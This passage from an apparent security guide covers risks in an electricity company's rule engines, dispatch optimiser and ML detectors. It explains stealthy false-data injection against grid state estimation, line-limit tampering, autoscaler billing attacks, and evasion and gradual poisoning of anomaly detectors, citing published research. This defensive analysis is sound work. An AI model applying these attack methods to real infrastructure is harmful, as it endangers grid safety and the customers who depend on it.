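Passing a few tests doesn't show that a rule is good. In *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026), 60 participants, mostly students, wrote 3,146 valid rules and could see the results of only some of the tests. On average, their rules caught 59 per cent of the malicious samples. Three experienced analysts did only slightly better, at 65 per cent, and participants who kept working after passing the visible tests didn't consistently improve. A more experienced reviewer may therefore miss the same gaps as the author, so it probably helps more to have someone else collect test cases that the author hasn't seen.

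#### Staged release

After its outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules to small groups of computers first, pausing before each wider release to check for crashes or a jump in false alarms. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out a similar plan for all configuration changes, with automatic reversal if a step fails. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant worldwide changes are rarely necessary, although security firms have a reason to hurry because attackers may already be using the technique that a new rule detects.

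The electricity company is under less pressure. It can run new switching rules alongside the old ones for a few weeks without showing operators the new advice, and have an engineer examine every case where it differs from the old.

#### A search for cases that no rule covers

In the example, the breaker and the relay each have two possible states, and each sensor has three (surge, no surge or unknown). That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, which an engineer can check in an afternoon. In four of them, sensor B recorded a surge but sensor A recorded no surge, even though A is nearer the start of the line. None of the three rules covers this contradiction, which probably means that a sensor is faulty or that someone has tampered with it. With 40 yes-or-no facts there would be more than a trillion combinations, so the company would have to replay past faults and use software to search for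 gaps in the rules.

Security teams compare their rules with catalogues of known attack techniques. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) cites a study that found Sigma rules for only 60 of 193 techniques. That count overstates protection, because it includes techniques whose rules may be easy to evade.

Language models can help fill the gaps. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) describes a system that generates versions of an existing rule for other techniques an attacker could switch to. Generated rules need the same tests and approval as any others, especially if the model drafts them from outsiders' reports, which are untrusted input.

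### Is standard software security enough?

There is a good case that rule-based systems need no special security measures. Access limits protect the rule file, patches fix the engine, and backups make it possible to undo a bad edit. The draft by Megas and colleagues assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, which would normally include these measures. The CrowdStrike crash also supports this view, since checking the length of a list and releasing updates in stages are ordinary software practices that CrowdStrike had not fully applied to its rules.

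Evasion is the main exception, because an attacker can evade a rule without breaking into the rule base or changing it, which leaves nothing for access controls to block or change records to show. Access controls also won't stop an analyst from adding a careless exclusion, because the analyst has permission to add it. Finding either problem takes someone who knows the subject well enough to notice what the rules leave out.

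Standard security and a thorough search for uncovered cases are probably enough for the switching adviser, as long as the company treats the rules as code. Its network alert rules need more, because intruders choose the activity those rules check. The company should regularly test the alert rules with variants of known attacks and consider adding a trained detector as a second layer.

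## Optimisation and scheduling systems

The company's scheduler, unlike the rule-based switching adviser, combines an objective function, the total cost of generation, with a set of constraints that every acceptable plan must meet. A general-purpose program called a solver then finds the cheapest plan that meets them all. Airlines assign crews and delivery firms plan routes in the same way.

The simplest common form is called a linear program:

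minimise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b

Here x is the plan, a list of the quantities the solver sets, such as the output of each station. The list c gives the unit cost of each quantity, so c·x is the total cost. Each row of the table A and the matching number in b form one constraint, such as "station 1 must produce no more than 80". The solver takes c, A and b as given, so anyone who can alter them can influence the plan without altering the solver.

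### One hour of dispatch

Suppose demand in the next hour is 100 megawatts (MW). A cheap plant can supply up to 80 MW, the most its power line can carry, at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). An expensive plant supplies the rest at 50 dollars per MWh. If x₁ and x₂ are the two plants' outputs, the solver minimises 20x₁ + 50x₂ subject to x₁ ≤ 80 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 100. (Multiplying the second constraint by −1 puts it in the standard form.) The best plan uses 80 MW from the cheap plant and 20 MW from the expensive one, which costs 80 × 20 + 20 × 50 = 2,600 dollars for the hour.

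Now an intruder changes the stored line limit from 80 to 50. The solver splits the work equally between the plants, and the hour costs the company 50 × 20 + 50 × 50 = 3,500 dollars, which is 900 dollars more than before. Customers still get all their power, no equipment is in danger and the plan satisfies every constraint.

A stored limit that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low. On a hot afternoon, the line sheds heat less well and its true limit drops to 50 MW. If the stored limit stays at 80 MW, because an intruder blocked the update or nobody sent one, the scheduler puts 80 MW on the line, 60 per cent more than it can safely carry. The cost is still the usual 2,600 dollars, so monitoring cost alone would not reveal the overload.

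| Stored limit (MW) | True limit (MW) | Cheap plant (MW) | Dear plant (MW) | Cost of the hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | $2,600 | Normal |
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | $3,500 | Company overpays |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 20 | $2,600 | Line overloads |

Both plants are running in all three cases, so according to the company's register, the scheduler can make these changes before an operator approves anything.

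The other inputs are just as sensitive. If someone raises the cheap plant's recorded price in c from $20 to $60, the solver assigns as much output as possible to the expensive plant. In a larger grid, A includes the share of each plant's output that flows over each line, and understating a share hides an overload. An intruder can also make the problem unsolvable. If the stored limits let the cheap plant supply only 80 MW and the expensive one only 10 MW, no plan reaches 100 MW and the solver returns no plan.

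Most solvers for linear programs also report a shadow price for each constraint, which is the saving from loosening it by one unit. For the cheap plant's line it is 30 dollars, the difference between the two plants' prices, and multiplying that by 30 MW gives the 900-dollar loss. The company can use shadow prices to decide which figures to protect first against costly tampering. Tampering with a figure whose shadow price is zero can still cause harm, because a large enough change can make a constraint that previously had no effect start to limit the solution.

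*A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) describes this kind of attack on real dispatch methods. The attacker falsifies line ratings that are updated as conditions change, which can raise costs or overload lines until they disconnect. The attacker also knows the grid's layout and the plants' capacities and costs, which an insider might know but most outsiders would not.

### How false readings pass the usual check

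The scheduler also needs current data from the grid, and meters sometimes fail. Control centres therefore use state estimation, which combines many readings to find the network state that best fits them. Because there are more readings than unknowns, a faulty meter's readings are usually inconsistent with the others.

In a substation where one line brings power in and two carry it out, the meters might read 60 MW in, and 40 and 20 MW out. If an attacker changes the 40 to 55, the outgoing lines appear to carry 75 MW although only 60 MW came in. The best-fitting estimate is then 65 MW in, and 50 and 15 MW out. Each reading is 5 MW off its estimate, so the program raises an alarm. But if the attacker also changes the incoming reading from 60 to 75, all three readings agree and the program raises no alarm.

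*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that this works in general. In its simplified model, the readings z depend on the grid's state x through z = Hx + e, where H is a table representing the grid's layout and electrical properties, and e is measurement error. The program calculates an estimate x̂ of the state, then raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large. The residual is the gap between the readings and those the estimate implies.

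The attacker picks any error c to put into the estimate (this c has nothing to do with the costs above) and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the attack leaves the residual unchanged and no alarm threshold can separate the two cases. In the substation, c is an extra 15 MW on the first outgoing line, and Hc adds 15 MW to the meter readings on both that line and the incoming line.

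The attacker needs to know H and to control the right meters or their data in transit. In a simulated grid with 300 buses (connection points), Liu and colleagues could usually put a chosen error into one part of the estimate by altering 10 of 1,122 meters. They also proved that an attack always exists if the attacker controls more meters than the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. The substation has three readings and two unknowns, so any two meters are enough.

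The same paper describes the obstacles an attacker would face. A grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and faults, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong.

#### What later work found

Corrupting an estimate of a power grid's state is much easier than damaging the grid. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated a 2,000-bus grid modelled on Texas. It was operated under the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits even if any one component fails. This normally leaves spare capacity on the lines, and attacks designed for a simpler dispatch method caused no overloads.

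The researchers then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the dispatch software, but the attacks still caused overloads only if another particular component also failed. They overloaded 8 of 25 target lines, mostly by less than 10 per cent, which gives operators time to react before a line overheats. One attack required control of measurements at more than 800 buses, almost half the system. Chu and colleagues point out that an attacker who could also physically disable lines would have little need for the false data.

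That result is reassuring for a grid run with the same safety margins. It is weaker evidence about a grid run closer to its limits. It also provides little evidence about attacks meant to waste money, because the simulated attacker was trying to overload lines.

The simplified model also favours the attacker. Real power flows aren't linear, so a fixed table H only approximates them. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), an attacker who knows the operator's current estimate can still avoid detection, but can hardly obtain it in practice. In *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that it is almost impossible in the realistic model to work out the necessary grid structure from measurements alone. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026)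 criticises earlier work for assuming that every bus has sensors and that the attacker can write to all of them.

For the electricity company, protecting the line limits in the scheduler's database is probably a higher priority than defending against coordinated meter attacks, because an attacker can change a limit with one stolen account and one edit.

### Attacks that run up a cloud bill

Some schedulers allocate computers, and strangers can reach these schedulers much more easily. The company rents the servers behind its customer assistant, and an autoscaler adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. Many autoscalers use a simple formula instead of a solver. The one in Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on many machines, adjusts the number of copies of a program to keep processor use near a target. If four copies are running at 100 per cent and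 the target is 50 per cent, it sets the desired number to eight.

Anyone who can send requests can therefore increase the bill. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) uses the name "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit pay-as-you-go billing to cause financial damage without stopping the service.

*DDoS Attack on Cloud Auto-scaling Mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) introduced the Yo-Yo attack. The attacker sends a burst of traffic until the autoscaler adds machines, stops until it removes them, and then repeats the cycle. The victim pays for idle machines after each burst, and users get slow responses at the start of each burst because new machines take time to start.

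*Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Ben David and Bremler-Barr, 2021) reports a test on Google's cloud in which bursts of attack traffic added 20 times the normal traffic for 10 minutes, followed by 20 minutes off. The number of machines rose from 4 to 32. After each burst, idle copies of the program kept running for about 5 minutes, and the machines for another 10. The paper measures economic damage as the average number of extra machines relative to normal operation. The bursts scored 5 and a constant flood scored 7, but the bursts needed only a third of the traffic, so they did more damage relative to the attacker's cost.

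The researchers also trained a detector that identified about 94 per cent of test cases correctly. They had only 21 attack samples, all from their own experiments, and don't promise the same accuracy on a live system. The detector needs at least three cycles of data, so at the default timing an attack must run for at least an hour and a half before it can be detected.

A system can waste money in this way without an attacker. In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) tripled the traffic to a small application on Amazon's cloud. Its front end expanded almost at once, but its database took nearly 20 minutes to settle, while the front end kept resending failed requests. Its running costs rose by up to 2,000 per cent at the peak, and the database ended up about 20 per cent larger than necessary. A short attack could start the same cycle, and the retries would keep it going after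 the attacker stopped. The proposed control turns retries off when failures persist and on again when they subside. In a second application, it cut the peak number of program copies from 616 to 209.

The simplest defence is a cap on the number of servers. Once the autoscaler reaches the cap, the bill stops rising but the service slows down, so a cap that is too low would hurt customers during a storm. The company should base the cap on traffic during past storms and send an alert to someone who can raise it.

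### Schedulers trained by reinforcement learning

A scheduler can also learn to make decisions through rewards instead of solving an explicitly defined optimisation problem. Researchers have worked on such systems for computing clusters for more than a decade, but operators don't use them at scale. The usual explanation is that these systems cope badly with late readings, unusual workloads and hostile inputs.

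In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) tested that explanation on three influential systems: DeepRM, which allocates resources to jobs; Decima, which orders the steps of large computing jobs; and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues. They predicted in advance that each would deteriorate more than a conventional controller under each of the three conditions. Seven of the nine predictions failed.

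Much of the learned schedulers' apparent advantage came from comparing them with weak alternatives. With readings 10 seconds late, the learned autoscaler beat the basic controller supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units. Its advantage over a controller like the one in Kubernetes was only 23 units, and under the other conditions the Kubernetes-like controller had the lower cost. Hostile inputs changed the learned systems' decisions, although the overall results held up in these simulators. This evidence doesn't establish whether learned schedulers are fragile or safe.

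An auditor can read a linear program's limits in the vector b, but a learned scheduler may have no such list, and an attacker may be able to poison what it learns from. Khilji and colleagues argue that a requirement the system must always meet doesn't belong in a reward, where training can trade it off against other goals. By the same reasoning, if the company trained a scheduler with a penalty for overloading a power line, the scheduler could learn to accept an overload whenever the savings were large enough.

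*Learning to Score* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, using reinforcement learning only to tune the weights in an existing cluster scheduler. The scheduler's algorithm still makes the scheduling decisions, so engineers can still enforce its fixed limits.

### The joint guidance on AI in industrial control

Operational technology is the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as generators and breakers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (3 December 2025) gives voluntary advice on using AI in this equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, wrote it with co-authors including the FBI, the US National Security Agency, and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

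The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and agents, but organisations may also apply it to traditional statistical modelling and logic-based automation. It mentions optimisation only briefly, as one use of statistical modelling. The scheduler's demand forecast is therefore clearly in scope, while applying the guidance to the solver is optional. The company would do better to apply it to the whole scheduler, because a bad schedule can damage a line whichever component caused it.

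The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. When a system only makes recommendations, they suggest putting these through the organisation's existing process for approving changes. The scheduler does both, because it needs approval for starts and stops but makes other adjustments itself. Approving every adjustment would probably be too slow, so the company could let the scheduler make small changes alone and require approval for large ones.

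The guidance also calls for fail-safes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance which results are bad enough to trigger the switch, and include the bypass procedure in their incident plans. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so each company has to set its own.

Their advice on language models is much firmer. Because these models can invent plausible but false information, they "almost certainly should not" make decisions about physical safety in operational technology. The company could still use one to summarise yesterday's schedule for managers. It shouldn't let one read a maintenance notice and enter the new line limit in b without an engineer's check, because that number determines how much current the line will carry.

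CISA and ASD's ACSC also prefer arrangements in which the industrial network sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. This suits the forecast, which only needs readings, but the scheduler needs a return path to send instructions to power stations. The company should restrict that path to power output instructions within set limits.

### Checks for a scheduler

#### Independent measurements

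The company needs a second source for each important figure, one that an intruder in the scheduler's database can't also change. For the cheap plant's line, this could be a temperature sensor with its own link to the control room. A second database that copies the first wouldn't help, because it would copy the intruder's changes too. The joint guidance suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and even their own senses. For example, a crew beside an overheated transformer may well notice the heat before the software detects it.

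To protect state estimation, Chu and colleagues suggest encrypting the measurements around vulnerable lines so that attackers can't modify them. They also suggest looking for unusual shifts in load, since their simulated attacks moved apparent demand between places without changing the total.

#### Hard limits outside the optimiser

A hard limit is one that the scheduler can't change or override, and its setting has to reflect current conditions. A protective relay set for 80 MW would not trip on the hot afternoon when the line can carry only 50 MW. A relay that responds to the line's temperature would disconnect the line in time, but the grid would then lose 80 of its 100 MW at once. The company should keep the relay as a last resort and add an earlier limit at the plant, where a local controller rejects any instruction above what the line can currently carry.

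#### A feasibility check on each plan

Before a plan takes effect, a small separate program can compute Ax and compare it with b. This takes far less computation than finding the plan, and the program can be short enough for an engineer to review completely. The program must use its own copy of the limits, based on the independent measurements. With the true limit of 50 MW, it would reject the plan that puts 80 MW on the line.

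The check won't catch the intruder who lowers the stored limit, because a schedule that keeps the line under 50 MW also keeps it under its true limit of 80 MW. The company can detect this change by solving the problem again with the independent figures and comparing the costs. A gap of 900 dollars would lead someone to the false limit. An alert for any limit that changes without a matching weather or maintenance record would also catch it, and is easier to set up.

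#### A rehearsed manual fallback

If the check rejects a plan, or the solver finds none, operators still have to supply the next hour's electricity. For the two plants, the fallback could be a printed instruction to run the cheap plant at 50 MW and meet the remaining demand from the expensive one. That plan is safe whether the line's true limit is 50 or 80 MW, and it costs 3,500 dollars an hour. If the line could carry 80 MW, the fallback costs 900 dollars an hour more than necessary, or 21,600 a day. An attacker who can repeatedly force the company to use its fallback therefore causes the same loss as one who falsifies the limit, so staff should investigate every unexplained switch to the fallback.

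Written instructions are little use if nobody has practised them, and the joint guidance warns that people who rely on AI lose the skills to work without it. The company could run one quiet shift every few months without the scheduler, using only the fallback's own data, and time how long operators take to produce each hour's plan. If they can't finish a plan before its hour begins, the company needs a simpler procedure or more people on the shift.

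## Prediction and anomaly detection systems

The company's detector and the scheduler's demand forecast both learn from past data. NIST describes predictive AI as using statistics and machine learning to analyse historical data and predict "future outcomes, trends, or behaviors". In practice, the category also includes systems that detect what is happening now, such as a fraudulent payment or an intruder's login. Many of these systems produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores need attention.

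### From a score to an alarm

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, such as network connections marked "normal" or "attack". It gives each new connection a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 this connection raises an alarm, and with 0.9 it doesn't. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. Anyone who can edit the threshold can stop the alarms without changing the model, so the threshold needs the same protection as the line limits in the scheduler.

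An anomaly detector can work without examples of attacks. It learns a baseline of normal behaviour and scores each new event by its distance from that baseline. For a household, the baseline could be last month's average daily energy use, and the score the percentage by which this week's average falls below it. If the baseline is 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day and the threshold is 30 per cent, a week at 6 kWh a day raises an alarm and a week at 8 kWh doesn't.

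The control network needs a more complicated baseline because many of its readings move together. A common method is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs an approximation of the readings from them. After training on normal data, it usually reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the error is used as the anomaly score.

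A high anomaly score means only that something is unusual. A family on holiday can get a high score because it uses almost no electricity, and an attacker who logs in with a stolen password during office hours may look ordinary.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the detector examines a million events a day and 10 of them are attacks. The base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, is 1 in 100,000. If the detector catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, it raises about 10 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If dismissing a false alarm takes one minute, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts just to dismiss false alarms.

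The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If b is the base rate, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events it flags), then

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens when f = b·d / (1 − b). For the company, f is then 0.0000099, or about 1 in 100,000.

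| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume a 99 per cent detection rate throughout. With the same model, the company can reduce false alarms only by raising the threshold, which also means missing more attacks. If the detection rate fell to 70 per cent at the lowest false-positive rate, 7 of 17 alarms would be real. That share, 41 per cent, is still hundreds of times higher than in the first row.

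*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument for a small office network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring about alarms long before the share fell that low. Axelsson assumed the numbers of records and intrusions, but the arithmetic applies to any rare event.

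Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides the problem. The company's detector is 99 per cent accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.999 per cent.

The company could improve the odds by looking for intrusions instead of single events. If the day's 10 attack events all belong to one intrusion, a detector that catches each event with a probability of one half would miss all 10 only about once in a thousand times. The company could then set a much higher threshold and still notice the intruder. This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the misses are independent, and events from one intrusion tend to resemble each other.

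### Three classes of attack

NIST (2025) classifies evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks partly by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which measurements the model uses. White-box tests show the worst case, although few real attackers know that much.

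#### Evasion

An evader must control the input and either have knowledge of the model or be able to see its decisions. The household in the example can evade the detector by tampering with its meter to report 7.5 kWh a day instead of 10, because a 25 per cent fall is below the threshold.

Attackers don't need many attempts to find such gaps. NIST says recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes an attack on one traffic detector that reached about 89 per cent of its eventual success rate after 1,000 probes. A busy server handles that many connections in seconds, so a count of total traffic wouldn't reveal the probing.

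Inside knowledge of a detector still helps an attacker. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) tested intrusion detectors for cars and found that black-box attacks on one dataset were significantly weaker than white-box ones. Even so, one method cut the detection rate of some detectors by about 20 per cent for nearly every kind of attack. Keeping the model and threshold secret therefore gives the company some protection, but not enough to rely on.

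Real attackers often use simple tricks to evade detection. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to analysts. Researchers found 100 pages among them that attackers had altered to evade the detector, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. None of these changes required advanced mathematics.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples with the correct labels to the training data. This takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers have broken many published defences soon after they appeared. For electricity theft, the company may do better to add a measurement that the customer can't tamper with, such as one from a meter on the transformer that feeds the street.

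#### Poisoning

An attacker who wants to poison a model has to get data into its training set. The attacker does not need to see the model, though knowing about it makes the attack more efficient. Attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, according to NIST, and others submitted near-copies of one piece of ransomware to the file-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. Both services kept learning from what outsiders sent them, as the company's detector does every month.

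Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 anomaly detectors on recordings from a small water-treatment plant built for research. The detectors were supposed to learn from normal data only, but the researchers added recordings of attacks equal to 1 to 10 per cent of the normal data. Detectors that score a reading by its distance from its nearest neighbours deteriorated most. Several simpler statistical methods stayed fairly stable, and the neural networks fell in between. A detector's performance when trained on clean data didn't predict how well it would handle contaminated training data.

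Adding random noise to normal records did comparatively little harm. As Ozbek and colleagues point out, that result covers only one size of noise. It is also weak evidence of how much harm an attacker could do by choosing the changes carefully.

Defenders can remove suspicious training samples, train several models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, or record where every sample came from. NIST calls attacks on a few chosen targets "notoriously challenging to defend against", because they may hardly change overall performance.

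#### Privacy attacks

Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. The simplest method relies on a model usually making smaller errors on records it was trained on. Other attacks reconstruct training records, estimate what share of them has some sensitive property, or build a copy of the model. Most need only query access, although some require the model's internal parameters.

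NIST gives no success rates for these attacks. It does report mathematical results showing that an attacker can't recover a model exactly from its outputs, and that finding even a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers may still get a copy close enough to test ways to evade the original in private.

Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record affects the result much. It limits membership inference and reconstruction but usually makes the model less accurate, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. The company's detector shows its scores only to staff, so an outsider has few ways to query it. If the company offered customers a web page that scored their own consumption, the page would provide the query access these attacks need, and the company should then limit the number of requests.

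### How an attacker can shift a baseline

A household that wants to report much less than 7.5 kWh a day can exploit the monthly retraining by reporting 25 per cent less each month than the last, going from 7.5 kWh to 5.6, 4.2 and then 3.2. Each month's false readings become the next month's baseline, so no drop exceeds the 30 per cent threshold and the detector raises no alarm. By the fourth month, the household pays for less than a third of its electricity.

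*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tested this idea on recordings from the same water-treatment plant. The attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants to report a false level later, so that a tank overflows or runs dry. Before the attack, the attacker gradually shifts the sensor's readings towards the planned false value while the detector, an autoencoder, keeps retraining. Readings that raise an alarm never enter the training data, so every step has to pass as normal.

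The simpler of the two methods the researchers tried hid all seven planned attacks when the detector processed two consecutive readings at a time. When the detector processed 30, the method hid six attacks and needed between 5 and 39 planted sequences for each, up from between 1 and 11. Lowering the detector's threshold also made poisoning harder, and on this dataset the researchers could reduce it to a quarter of its original value without causing false alarms. The company could try both changes at little cost.

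These experiments favour the attacker in some ways. Kravchik and colleagues modelled only three or four signals at a time, simulated the attacks on recorded data and assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. They also note that ordinary changes in a plant can undo slow poisoning, and that a longer attack gives operators more time to notice it.

NIST discusses this kind of attack under availability poisoning, which usually degrades a whole model and so shows up in standard performance figures. But the attacker in the water plant case wants to hide one planned event without affecting normal operation, so a company that watched only the overall figures could miss the attack.

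#### Honest drift

Data also changes for harmless reasons, and engineers call this drift. Customers buy heat pumps, summers get hotter and the company replaces old equipment. A detector that is never retrained will eventually raise alarms about these changes. Kravchik and colleagues cite a case in which drift between two recordings from one plant made a detector trained on the older data useless. Stopping the retraining would therefore prevent this kind of poisoning but might leave the detector unusable.

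Legitimate drift can also hide an attack. In a greenhouse, plant growth and the seasons change the normal conditions, and *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can add a slow shift of their own. Drift detectors don't necessarily catch this. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) explains that an attacker who controls some sensors can act slowly enough to avoid triggering either the intrusion detector or the drift detector.

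Electricity theft and home insulation both lower a household's meter reading, so the electricity company can't tell them apart from that meter alone. Mild weather lowers consumption across the whole street, and insulation lowers the amount of electricity that flows into the house. Theft lowers only the reported amount, so the household readings add up to less than the transformer delivers. If 20 households each use 10 kWh a day and one meter records only 3.2 kWh, then 6.8 kWh is missing, or 3.4 per cent of the street's total. Losses in the wires can be about as large, so the company should look for a gap that grows over several months.

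### Why laboratory results mislead

Suppliers and researchers often report that their detectors are more than 99 per cent accurate, but buyers have long had reasons to doubt such figures. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined machine learning for intrusion detection and identified several problems, including unrealistic comparisons and a gap between what an anomaly detector measures and what an operator needs to know.

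Arp, Quiring and colleagues later looked for ten common faults in 30 papers from four leading security conferences (*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, 2020). Every paper had at least three. In 90 per cent, the data at least partly misrepresented the real problem. In 73 per cent, the model had access to some information it wouldn't have in real use, such as data from the future. The reviewers were experienced researchers who gave the papers the benefit of the doubt, so the true numbers may be higher.

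Arp and colleagues showed how flawed recordings of network traffic can inflate a detector's results. They compared an advanced intrusion detector, made of 13 autoencoders, with a simple rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged unusual counts. When both were allowed to flag one harmless packet in 1,000, the advanced detector caught 88.2 per cent of the malicious packets and the simple rule caught 99.6 per cent. The recording made the task too easy because normal traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. The simple rule might do badly on a real network, but its success means that results from this recording can't justify using the more complex detector.

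In another experiment, two programs learned to recognise malicious Android apps. The harmless examples came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. For one program, a link to Google's store became one of the strongest signs that an app was safe. When all the apps came from Google's store, the share of malicious apps this program caught fell from 96 to 85 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent.

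#### Do recent studies have the same faults?

Several studies from 2026 do, though many now admit them or try to prevent them.

The data is still a problem. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) found that most papers in its literature search only reused existing datasets. A popular one from 2018 contains ten days of traffic generated in a laboratory. *ST-GAT* (2026) notes that this dataset has labelling errors and flaws introduced by the program that summarised the traffic. Models can also learn shortcuts. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites work in which models memorised port numbers and network addresses. It also cites a 91-study survey that attributed near-perfect scores to biased evaluation.

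Test data still leaks into training. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial systems, warns that random splitting can put neighbouring moments of one attack into both the training and the test data. The study by Ozbek and colleagues has a version of this problem, because it split the water-plant recordings without preserving their order for 10 of its 11 detectors. Some of the attack readings planted in the training data may therefore be almost identical to attack readings in the test data, which would exaggerate the damage to detectors that compare nearest neighbours. The study discloses this procedure and uses a stricter split by time for the remaining detector.

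*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows how hard it is to remove every leak. It guards against four kinds, including clues in addresses and timestamps, but acknowledges that related events from one attack campaign could still cause leaks. It recommends keeping all data from one computer or session on the same side of the split.

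Tests against evasion have limits too. Both *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) and *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) alter the numbers that summarise a connection, such as its packet count, rather than the traffic itself. Both say that a real attacker may be unable to produce some of the altered connections. These examples don't show whether such faults have become rarer since Arp and colleagues counted them, but a high score in a paper is still weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the company's own network.

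### NIST's outline for predictive AI

NIST's January 2026 outline applies its general security controls to two use cases, predictive maintenance and screening job applicants. In both, the organisation keeps updating the model. The maintenance system learns from the repairs that proved necessary, and the recruitment system learns from the results of interviews and hires.

Both updates can train a model on the results of its own decisions. When the maintenance system has a transformer part replaced early, nobody learns whether the part would have failed, just as nobody learns whether an applicant rejected by the recruitment system would have done well. An attacker who causes a wrong prediction may therefore also affect later training, and the resulting records may not correct the mistake. The company could make some decisions independently of the model, for example by having recruiters read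 a random sample of rejected résumés.

The outline is incomplete and gives detailed notes for only eleven controls. Several of them suit the company's detector well:

- Least privilege: the training process, the running model and the monitoring software each get their own account, with access only to the data they need. An intruder who takes over the running model then can't rewrite its training data.
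- Baseline configuration: the record of approved settings includes the model's design, its software libraries and its data pipeline. (This baseline is a list of settings, not the detector's picture of normal behaviour.)
- Impact analysis: staff check how even a minor change affects the model's behaviour, because a small change in configuration can alter its results considerably.
- Quality metrics: nobody puts a model into use until it meets measures that the organisation has set.
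- Monitoring: automated tools look for signs of evasion, poisoning and attempts to extract the model, and notify the right people.

NIST also proposes controlling the origin of data and accepting inputs only from trusted sources. Restricting sources is practical for maintenance sensors inside a locked substation, but a recruitment system has to accept résumés from strangers. The organisation can still restrict the résumés' file format and length, and should assume that some applicants will tailor what they write to the model.

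The quality metrics matter most for the base-rate problem. NIST lets each organisation choose the measures, so a company could satisfy the control with an accuracy figure that doesn't show how well its system detects rare attacks. The electricity company should instead specify precision, detection rate and the number of alarms a day.

### Tests for a detector

#### Precision at the real base rate

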